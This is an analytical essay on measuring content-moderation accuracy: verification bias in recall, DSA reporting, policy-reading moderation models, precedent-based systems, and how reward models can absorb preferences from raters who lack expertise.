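A wrong decision can keep having effects after people have corrected its results. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing that a Facebook user in Colombia posted in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The drawing altered the crest of the national police to show three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed the post 16 months later because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, a store of digital fingerprints that Meta compares with posts. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to this bank, which was for criminal organizations, although Meta requires two reviewers to agree on additions to such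 banks.

Meta had also removed the same image from other accounts. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 (98%). The appeals and removals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank about a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. The user in the case had also appealed, but Meta kept the post down under a different rule, against inciting violence. Meta later decided that the cartoon broke neither rule and reversed the remaining removals. The Board learned how many posts Meta had removed, but Meta did not allow it to publish the number.

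Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action against a banked image after a small number of successful appeals until somebody reviews the image again. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt it. The company refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that a later step may fix an earlier error. That is a fair point about a single component, but in this case the later step fixed 210 posts without fixing the cause of the errors.

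The cartoon case involved a matching bank rather than a trained classifier, and its error was a harmless post recorded as a violation, whereas escalation-only rules mainly cause violations to be recorded as harmless. The second difference makes the month's delay more worrying. Wrongful removals are easier to notice because people whose posts disappear have a reason to appeal. When a threat stays up, its writer has no reason to complain, and if the person who reported it appeals, Meta's system may close the appeal without a review, as happened in Peru. If 210 successful appeals did not correct one stored decision, a single finding by a specialist may well leave the frontline labels on similar posts unchanged.

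Appeals are also a poor measure of overall accuracy. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the European Union overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through the platforms' own procedures. People presumably contest the decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate among uncontested decisions is probably lower. The figure is even less useful for estimating how many violations nobody acted on.

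### Apparent and true recall

Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts break a rule. A model flags 300 posts, 100 of which are violations, and specialists review all 300. They also review a random sample of 194 (2%) of the 9,700 unflagged posts and find 2 violations.

The model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 100 out of 300, or 33%. This figure is reliable because specialists reviewed every flagged post. Recall, the share of all violations that the model finds, is harder to measure. The model flagged 100 of the 102 violations in the records, so its recall appears to be 98%. But there were actually 200 violations, so its true recall is 50%.

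Medical researchers call this verification bias. A patient with a positive screening test usually gets a more definitive examination, while most patients with a negative test do not, so many of the cases that the test misses never enter the data. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a simple correction. It assumes that the reviewed negatives are typical of all negatives and scales them up:

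missed violations = 9,700 × 2/194 = 100

recall = 100 / (100 + 100) = 50%

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example in which both groups need scaling. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans, and biopsies of 75 of these find cancer in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, and biopsies of 40 of these find cancer in 5. From the biopsies alone, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. When the biopsy results are scaled up to all 500 patients, the scan detects about 67 of 117, or 57%.

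The title of their paper refers to a weakness of the correction, which can depend on a handful of missed cases. The corrected recall would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers, and 87% if they had found 1. One published study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100%, because none of the patients who tested negative and had the definitive examination had the disease. If one of them had, the figure would have been 70%.

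Corrected recall in the moderation example is just as sensitive to chance. A random sample of 194 posts contains 2 of the 100 missed violations on average, but there is a 13% chance that it contains none, which would make the corrected recall 100%. With 1 violation it would be 67%, and with 3 it would be 40%. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the definitive examination, and found that the corrected measure of how well a test ranks patients was about as uncertain as in a study of 100 patients who had all been examined.

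### When escalation chooses the sample

A larger sample reduces this uncertainty but does not correct the bias if the reviewed posts are unrepresentative. Suppose nobody draws a random sample, and the specialists see unflagged posts only through escalation. Of those posts, they see 10% of the violations and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Violations | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all reviewed | 100 | 200 | 300 |
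| Not flagged | 100 | 9,600 | 9,700 |
| Not flagged, in the 2% random sample | 2 | 192 | 194 |
| Not flagged, escalated | 10 | 96 | 106 |

Without a correction, recall appears to be 100 out of 110, or 91%. The Begg and Greenes method estimates 9,700 × 10/106 = 915 missed violations, which makes recall 100 out of 1,015, or about 10%. True recall is 50%. The method overestimates missed violations because it applies the violation rate among escalated posts, 9.4%, to all unflagged posts, where the actual rate is 1.0%.

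The method works if the decision to review a post depends only on whether the model flagged it and is otherwise random, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Researchers can relax this condition when they have recorded the other reasons for a review. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, for example, extends the method to patients who had three screening tests. A platform could similarly make separate estimates for posts with and without user reports. De Groot and colleagues also recommend estimating the missing results from everything known about each patient. But all these methods assume that nothing outside the data influenced who got checked, and researchers can't test that assumption with the data alone. For example, a platform may decide whether to review a veiled threat based on what a partner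 organization knows about the writer.

Another problem arises when different posts get different kinds of review. De Groot and colleagues discuss a medical example, a study of a quick test for elbow fractures in which patients try to straighten the arm. Those who could not were meant to have an X-ray, while those who could were meant to get a phone call about a week later. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. 181 of the patients who passed the test had an X-ray anyway, and a correction based on these patients showed that passing the test was less reliable at ruling out a fracture than the study had reported and fell short of the desired 97%.

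Frontline and specialist reviews differ even more, because only specialist review can find violations of an escalation-only rule. If frontline reviewers had checked the random sample of 194 posts, they would have recorded no violations, and the corrected recall would have been 100%. If they had also checked the 300 flagged posts, they would have recorded the model's 100 correct flags as false alarms. Training the next model on those labels would then lower its scores for the violations that the current model had found.

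Selection can also distort measures of how well a model ranks cases. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated a classifier with an 83% chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one. When the test data contained only the half of cases that this classifier scored highest, the measured figure fell to 72%, because the data no longer included the low-scoring cases that it could easily tell from the high-scoring ones. The figure was 94% when the test data were selected using a different classifier with unrelated scores, and 68% when the two classifiers' scores were partly correlated.

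The rise to 94% comes from an extreme setup in which the two classifiers' scores together almost fully determine the outcome. The change of direction still matters for moderation, because tests on a model's own flags may understate how well it ranks, while tests on posts that partners and journalists escalated could overstate or understate it. Cook proposes a correction that recovers the true 83% in the first case, but it assumes that scores and risks follow a bell-shaped distribution.

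### Accuracy reporting under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report precision and recall, because the usual measure, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost meaningless when violations are rare.

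They demonstrate this with a simple filter that removes any comment containing one of ten keywords. They applied it to about 1.7 million news comments; human annotators had labeled 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but its precision was 58% and it found only 33% of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate.

The EU has since asked for more detail. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the official reporting template requires "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and an explanation of how the platform calculated them. The wording is awkward because recall depends on missed violations, which removed content doesn't include. To calculate recall, a platform also has to review posts that stayed up, and the result will depend on how it chose them.

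The first transparency reports in the new format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports of eight large social media platforms and the platforms' entries in a public database of moderation decisions. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports contradicted their database entries.

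Outsiders can estimate recall only roughly. Wei and colleagues tried to do so for personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. They sorted the visible comments in each community into eight equal groups by a classifier's score, labeled 50 random comments from each group, and averaged the results. With this method, called stratified sampling, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people decide the labels and every visible comment can be selected.

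The removed comments were a bigger obstacle. Wei and colleagues did not have complete records of them, so they could not tell how many had been personal attacks. They assumed that all of them were, which gives the highest value that recall could have:

| Community | Visible comments that were personal attacks | Comments removed | Upper bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.91% |
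| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.92% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 14.97% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.20% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.72% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.62% |

An upper bound on recall is much more informative when it is low. Even if every removal in r/politics was for a personal attack, moderators removed only about a tenth of the attacks, which fits the low removal rates that Park and colleagues found on Reddit. In r/legaladvice the upper bound is 84%, but moderators there remove many comments for being off topic. If a tenth of their removals were for personal attacks, recall would be 34%.

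The published margins of error also seem too narrow. The paper estimates the rate of visible attacks in r/legaladvice at between 1.25% and 1.75%, but by its own calculation that precision would require about 5,000 labels, and the researchers had 400. Margins four times as wide would still leave the upper bound for r/politics below 15%. The figures also combine removals by people and by software, whereas the legal requirement concerns only automated systems.

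Personal attacks were a convenient choice because they are fairly common and annotators can usually recognize them from the text. Wei and colleagues calculate that a simple random sample needs about 9,500 labels to estimate a rate of 1 in 100 to within 20%, and about 96,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed on Reddit by 15% to 42%. A specialist would have to provide each of those labels for a veiled-threat rule.

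## Models that are given the written rule

A policy-reading model is a language model that takes the text of a rule and an item, such as a post, and answers whether the item breaks the rule. Unlike a classifier trained on past decisions, it receives the rule itself, so it can apply a rewritten rule without new training. This could help with escalation-only rules, because the text explains what the rule prohibits even when the records contain almost no violations.

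OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models of this type, which are versions of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool to label content under a written policy, rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. The experts' labels teach the model how to apply a written rule, and it can then apply rules that were not in its training data.

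Models often make mistakes when they apply written rules. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which models received several policies at once and had to give the right answer under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this for 46.3% of items, its original version for 32.5%, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores, because a single mistake fails the whole item. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each policy would be right on all ten only 48% of the time.

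OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform is unlikely to have that many labels for a rule it enforces only on escalation.

### Reading the rules on Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could apply the rules of Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. The researchers gave the models the rules but did not train them on Bluesky's decisions. Two of the researchers judged each post to determine the correct answer, and a third settled disagreements.

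In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the rules. Bluesky's moderation system had caught 12% of these violations. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, found 67%, and 55% of the posts it flagged were real violations. Since the sample contained only about 27 violations, these percentages are rough.

The researchers also collected 1,000 unlabeled posts that resembled ones Bluesky had labeled. They judged 34.6% of these to be violations. Four models found 84% to 88% of the violations, and 72% to 80% of their flags were correct. Engineers who trained a classifier on Bluesky's labels and treated unlabeled posts as acceptable would have given it all of these violations as examples of acceptable content.

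When models had only a short description of each label, they flagged far more posts than people did. Giving them detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved their flagging rate and improved F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 25%.

However, the detailed rules came from Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels automatically. Human moderators assign the labels for threats, intolerance and rudeness, and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules they follow. A model that reads only the public version of a rule enforced only on escalation may similarly lack the guidance that specialists use.

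### When the verdict contradicts the rule

A platform that wants a more accurate or cheaper model may train one on its enforcement records, which are its largest collection of verdicts. Of the 1,000 similar posts discussed earlier, 800 break an escalation-only rule, but only 80 are recorded as violations. Each training example now contains the rule as well as a post and its recorded verdict. In 720 examples, the post breaks the rule but the verdict is "allowed".

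A model that applied the rule perfectly would agree with the records on the 80 recorded violations and the 200 harmless posts, or 28% of the time, while a model that always answered "allowed" would agree 92% of the time. Training for agreement with the records therefore teaches the model to discount the rule's text. If r is that text, the score that best fits the records is p(x, r) · e(x, r), where p is the chance of a violation and e is the enforcement rate. Reading the rule can help the model estimate p, but multiplying by e still lowers the score.

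The model wouldn't necessarily discount every rule. Frontline reviewers enforce many rules fairly consistently, and the text of those rules predicts the verdict well. The model could learn to apply them and to answer "allowed" for anything under Meta's heading about additional context. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues, in which correct examples made an error more specific, suggest that training on both kinds of rules could make it easier to learn the difference between them. This behavior would match the instructions for frontline reviewers if the model replaced them, but the platform couldn't use the same model to find cases for its specialists.

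No published experiment appears to have trained a policy-reading model on enforcement records. The closest evidence is on whether existing models depend on the specific rule that an item breaks. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave models a list of rules and an item that violated at least one, then deleted only the violated rules, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply supplied policies, switched in only 36%.

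DynaGuard and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B make the fairest comparison, because their F1 scores with the full list were almost the same, at 56.6% and 55.1%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown how differently they used the rules. When Li and colleagues changed the order of the rules in another test, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning model's hardly changed. They conclude that specialized training eroded the ability to reason about policies. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, and reasoning takes much longer.

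Other specialized safety models have similar trouble. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and it still scored lower than that model when given the full policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes an image model, QwenGuard, that rejected content even when the supplied policy permitted it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that existing models often recognize risky images but do not reliably follow a changed policy.

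In several of these tests, the models were too strict because they relied on a learned idea of what is unsafe. Training on enforcement records would instead make them too lenient. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety models from the Chinese company Alibaba, provides some evidence for this. In early experiments, doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set led a model to change some borderline items from "unsafe" to "safe". Unchecked negatives in enforcement records also increase the proportion of "safe" examples.

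### Teaching a model to follow the text

CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) is a model whose training makes it hard to succeed without reading the rule. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) begins with a description of moderation that closely matches the Meta cases. Escalation teams can use a broader understanding of the platform's priorities, but they work too slowly to do this for more than "a tiny fraction of all moderation decisions". Companies write their policies as exact codes so that frontline reviewers will apply them consistently, and train models to predict the reviewers' decisions.

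CoPE learns from contradictory examples, in which the same post appears with several policies and its label depends on the policy. For instance, a broad hate speech policy might prohibit subtle slights against many groups, while a narrow one prohibits only violent threats against a few, so a remark that breaks the first can be allowed under the second. The model can't determine the label from the post alone, so it has to use the policy's text.

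Enforcement records also contain contradictory labels, but in these records the verdict can change while the rule stays the same. The rule's wording can't account for the difference, so a model has to predict it from something else, such as how famous the target is.

The method requires policies clear enough that people reading them independently give nearly the same labels. If a policy is vague, a model can do well by guessing what most people would find offensive. The researchers used a procedure called binocular labeling to find unclear wording:

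1. They wrote a policy and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrite it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labeled the same posts under each version.
3. The researchers set aside the posts on which the labels matched. They read the others and chose the label that better fit the policy.
4. They revised the policy to remove the ambiguities they had found, then repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

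People read only the posts that SafetyKit labels differently under the two versions of the policy, which saves a great deal of labeling work. But if it mislabels a post in the same way under both versions, nobody sees the mistake. Weber and colleagues' corrections to German hate speech labels had the same limitation. Agreement between the two versions is evidence that the tool applies the policy consistently, but doesn't establish that it applies the policy correctly.

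For each subject, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive versions. In some subjects they also made small changes, such as removing one protected group from the list, which gave them about 15 to 25 policies for the same posts. They used the results to fine-tune Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. CoPE answers only 1 or 0, and it takes less than a fifth of a second. The table gives its F1 scores on posts and policy versions that were not in the training data:

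| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

CoPE equaled or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, in every row. But most of the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, which probably favors CoPE, and its lead disappeared on the outside dataset. The test policies were also new but covered familiar subjects, so the scores don't show how well CoPE would handle an entirely new type of rule.

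CoPE performed worst on harassment. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject. Whether something is harassment often depends on the relationship between two people, and many of Meta's escalation-only bullying rules depend on whether the target objects. The researchers also trained and tested CoPE on violent threats but published no separate scores for them.

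*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a related approach for models that monitor AI agents. The training data included altered policies and altered behavior, because the same action can be acceptable under one policy and prohibited under another. A 4-billion-parameter model was 89.3% accurate on the paper's own test and 71.8% on DynaBench, another test of user-written policies. Training on contrasting policies seems to help, but a good score on policies from the same source as the training data may overstate how well the skill transfers.

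### Rules that need facts from outside the post

A model that follows the text of an escalation-only rule can still fail. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts with almost the same threatening words, the rule's text doesn't help a model find the 300 real threats. Meta's rule for veiled threats requires a context signal as well as a threat signal, so the best answer is that the post doesn't contain enough information to decide.

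CoPE can't give that answer. Chakrabarti and colleagues also deliberately left out criteria that depend on outside information, such as whether a claim is true or what the author intended. Leaving them out makes sense for teaching a model to follow a text, but it excludes much of what specialists do.

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize when they lack the facts to decide. The researchers split public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules, each about what a post shows, the setting in which people see it, or its purpose. They also recorded 92 relations between rules. For example, an exception may override a prohibition, as when a policy bans images of sexual violence but allows them if someone shares them to condemn the violence.

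Experts then matched 2,166 combinations of image and text to these rules. In 1,248 of the combinations, a missing fact about the audience or purpose could change the outcome. Models had to identify which rules applied, work out how the rules were related, say whether there was enough information, and decide the case once they had the missing facts.

The models had difficulty judging whether there was enough information. On a scale where random guessing scores about 50, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.6. The best model, a small open one, scored 64.5, while human experts scored 88.9. Giving the models explicit rules and relations raised scores by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. These were leading models in spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

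Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models force a decision when they should remain uncertain. They cite cases where the outcome couldn't be decided from the text, the image or both together, on which GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% and Claude 7.4%. But the two models did little better, at 16.2% and 8.2%, on cases where the text, the image and the two together were each enough to decide. A case seems to count as correct only if the model answers all three versions correctly, which random guessing would achieve 12.5% of the time. The scores are better evidence that the models couldn't judge whether they had enough information than that they leaned toward deciding.

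Models still made mistakes when they were given the missing facts. They had to decide the same case for different audiences and purposes, and the best model got every version right in 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for experts. A platform that added account histories and partner reports to a model's input would still need to check that the model used them correctly. Veiled threats could be harder than these cases, since the researchers excluded rules that require private information about users.

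Qwen3Guard can label an item "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe, meaning that whether it is harmful depends on context or on which policy applies. A company can then choose to count such items as unsafe or safe. The better choice differed between two sets of user requests labeled under different policies. Counting "controversial" as unsafe gave the largest version an F1 of 91.4% on the first set and 68.8% on the second, while counting it as safe gave 76.0% and 81.3%.

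The Qwen Team had few examples that people had marked as controversial, so it used models to find more. It trained a stricter and a more lenient model on one half of the data, applied both to the other half, and marked an item "controversial" when they disagreed. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. This identifies items near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but it misses items that need more context when both models agree, such as a coded threat that both label "safe".

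### Asking about features or asking about the rule

A platform might try to simplify a difficult rule by splitting it into factual questions, such as whether a post names a target, mentions a place or refers to past conflict. Reviewers or models would answer the questions, and software would combine the answers into a verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this can produce harsher verdicts than asking directly whether the post breaks the rule.

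The researchers invented four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure in the dress code. One group of online workers said which features were present, without being told the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker found any of the three. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. For each code, 20 people in each group judged 2,000 images or comments.

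The feature questions produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. Telling the first group about the setting, such as an office or school, did not remove the difference. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging whether a rule was broken, because a wrong accusation could harm someone.

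Models trained on the feature answers were also harsher, wrongly calling more items violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were randomly corrupted. The training verdicts for policy-reading models could come from frontline checklists, and such verdicts might be too harsh for rules that the checklist covers. For escalation-only rules, missing enforcement makes the records too lenient. The two errors would not reliably cancel out, because they affect different rules and different posts.

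The experiment used fictional rules and avoided features that require special knowledge or a judgment about intent. For comments, the setting closest to moderation, the two groups gave significantly different labels to only 3.5% of items. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size in real moderation is uncertain.

Unclear wording is a separate problem because two models can follow the same sentence and reach different verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes two remedies based on American law. One is to tell a model which method of interpretation to use, much as courts use established principles to read statutes. The other is to keep revising a rule until models apply it more consistently, as agencies and legislatures do with unclear rules. Both showed some promise in early tests, but clearer wording can't supply missing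 facts about the people involved.

### Deciding by precedent

Some systems compare a new post with earlier decisions instead of relying on a rule's text. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CaseLaw, built by a team at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social platform RedNote. A language model first turns each post into a short structured description that keeps the most telling phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its stored label if the new post is similar enough. The system assigns the label with the most votes, or sends the post to a person if no case votes.

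Twenty senior moderators started the library by labeling cases in five rounds. Pairs of reviewers independently checked a random 10% of each round, and the moderators had to redo a batch unless agreement exceeded 95%. Later cases come from the platform's own logs. Moderators check a sample of each batch, which can enter the library if at least 95% of the sampled labels match their judgments. When a policy changes, they search for the affected cases and update the labels.

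The researchers tested CaseLaw on posts that set men and women against each other, sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change altered the correct label for 20% of the posts. CaseLaw's average recall fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. CaseLaw's access to updated labels probably explains part of its advantage. Class-RAG, another system with an editable library, fell from 78.6% to 66.1%.

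Labels could meet the 95% standard without reflecting an escalation-only rule. Suppose a batch of 10,000 posts contains 200 violations of such a rule, all labeled "safe", and every other label is correct. The labels would agree with a perfect reviewer's 98% of the time, so the batch would usually pass. If the people checking it had no authority to apply the rule, they would find no errors.

Once these cases are in the library, their recorded labels are counted as votes on new posts. If a new violation is judged by the labels of 16 earlier true violations, and each had a 10% chance of being recorded correctly, the chance that at least half of those labels are "violating" is less than 1 in 10,000. The provision for sending unusual posts to a person wouldn't help, because the new post closely resembles cases in the library.

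Even correct labels can hurt performance if one kind is rare. In another test, the researchers kept the library at 40,000 cases but changed the balance of labels. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the least common, recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Rules enforced only on escalation could easily produce a larger imbalance.

A precedent lets one specialist's decision apply to many similar posts, which is useful when specialists can review only a few. This should work well for copies of the Ronaldo video, but it is risky for veiled threats, because a finding about a writer with a record of harassment could count against someone who used the same words as a joke.

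Past decisions can also be given to a general-purpose model as examples. In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 did almost equally well with written rules (F1 score of 0.60) and with the best selection of past decisions (0.59), but the examples took about three times as much time and money. A model given written rules also doesn't inherit gaps in past enforcement, unless someone has trained it to ignore the rules.

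### Moving review to language models

Companies have begun to use policy-reading models in their own products. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its Safety Reasoner model was a core part of its safety systems. The model checks images and videos as OpenAI's models generate them. For some recent launches, safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI often starts with a strict policy for a new product and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. Meta announced a similar, gradual move to more advanced AI systems in 2026.

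Some models still have fixed rules. *Iris Content Guard* (November 2026) presents a model for reviewing conversations that receives no policy when it makes a decision. The researchers gave their 14-category policy to six of the seven comparison models.

One reason to keep simpler models is cost. In the Bluesky study, the open model Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with images per minute when given the full policy. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, or roughly 2,600 per minute. Processing them all as they were posted would take more than 50 copies of the model running constantly. Bluesky may be able to afford that, but the largest platforms have far more posts.

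OpenAI deals with this in areas such as biology and self-harm by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. It designs them to miss very little relevant content. A social platform that copied this might train the first classifier on its enforcement records, and that classifier would give low scores to the violations that reviewers had never recorded. If it passed on 30% of coded threats and the policy-reading model recognized 90% of those, the whole system would find 27% of coded threats. A test on the posts that reached the second model would still show a recall of 90%.

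## Preference labels and reward models when few answers reach a specialist

Developers of AI assistants also rely on labels from people who may not know a rule or have the expertise to apply it. To produce a preference label, a rater reads a user's request and two possible answers, then picks the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that comparisons have been especially influential for language models because fixed measures of quality work poorly on text.

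Suppose an assistant's rules prohibit recommending a certain combination of medicines. A doctor would notice when an answer breaks the rule, but a rater without medical training may see only a clear, confident answer next to a vague one. If doctors look at only a few such pairs, most of the labels could favor the dangerous answer. This is worse than what usually happens in moderation data, where a missed violation is labeled harmless, because a preference label can mark the violation as the better of two answers.

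### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, which developers then use to train the assistant. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, describe the usual way to build one. Engineers copy a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on preference labels with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

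Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between them. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the labels as closely as possible. If raters compare the same two kinds of answer many times and A wins a share w of the comparisons, the best fit is

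r(A) − r(B) = ln(w / (1 − w))

The reward model therefore learns how often raters chose an answer, much as a moderation classifier learns how often reviewers recorded a violation. The formula does not represent who made the choice or which rules that person knew.

### Questions that a rater can't judge

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the guidelines for contract workers who rated answers from Google's Gemini. Workers had previously skipped tasks that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or math. According to Android Authority, the contractor GlobalLogic now told them to stop skipping these tasks, rate the parts they understood, and note their lack of knowledge. They could still skip prompts missing a lot of information and harmful content that requires special consent forms, according to a summary on thenote.app.

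One worker objected that the change would keep difficult prompts from reaching people with more expertise. Google replied that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms and were one of several ways to measure performance, so it may never have used them to train a reward model. If a company does train on such ratings, its engineers can use the notes to separate informed choices from guesses.

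*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that all prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial topics went from the start to annotators with extra training in ethics and safety, from the Polish research institute NASK. This is sensible when the topic is obvious. A dangerous request in innocent wording would presumably go to the other annotators, who had passed a qualification test but lacked the extra training.

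Developers sometimes discard hard cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences* that the public version of HelpSteer2, Nvidia's preference dataset of about 12,000 pairs, leaves out pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. If a specialist had disagreed with several ordinary raters about a pair, such a filter could remove the specialist's label along with theirs.

Another option is to let raters decline to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering "unsure" or "cannot judge", since a forced choice may not reflect any preference. When Lu and colleagues built the RuleSafe-VL test, annotators flagged a case for an adjudicator if labeling it would have required guessing about a user's history, identity or intent.

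### An illustration with two kinds of rater

The numbers in this example are invented. In every pair, one answer follows a rule and the other breaks it. Specialists always choose the answer that follows the rule, but ordinary raters choose it only 30% of the time because the other answer looks more helpful.

Suppose specialists label a random 10% of the pairs and always choose the answer that follows the rule, while the other labelers choose it 30% of the time. That answer then wins 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37% of comparisons. Its score relative to the other answer is ln(0.37 / 0.63) = −0.53, so the reward model gives the rule-breaking answer the higher score.

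| Share of pairs that specialists label | Rule-abiding answer wins | Its score relative to the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 10% | 37% | −0.53 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 86% | +1.8 |

This reward model would predict 63% of new labels from the same raters. That might not alarm an engineer who tested it, since Wang and colleagues cite a similar level of agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

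Specialists would have to label about 29% of the pairs to reverse the preference. In general, the share they need to label is (0.5 − q) / (1 − q), where q is the chance that an ordinary rater chooses the rule-abiding answer. That share is 9% if q is 0.45 and 44% if q is 0.10, so specialists are needed most for rules where ordinary raters tend to prefer the answer that breaks the rule.

The last row of the table describes pairs with a visible cue, such as the word "overdose" in the request, that sends 80% of them to specialists. In these pairs, the rule-abiding answer scores 1.8 higher. If a tenth of all pairs contain the cue and specialists still label 10% of the total, they see only about 2% of the pairs without the cue, where the rule-abiding answer scores 0.77 lower. The reward model learns to favor answers that follow the rule when the word appears and answers that break it when the word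 is absent. If engineers tested the model only on requests containing "overdose", it would seem to have learned the rule.

Taking a majority vote can make the problem worse. If one rater in ten is a specialist and three raters from this mixed pool judge each pair independently, the rule-abiding answer wins the majority vote only 31% of the time. Its relative score falls from −0.53 to −0.80.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the training data, including the criteria the rater applied. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines labels from different hidden contexts the way a Borda count does. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns a point for every option ranked below it.

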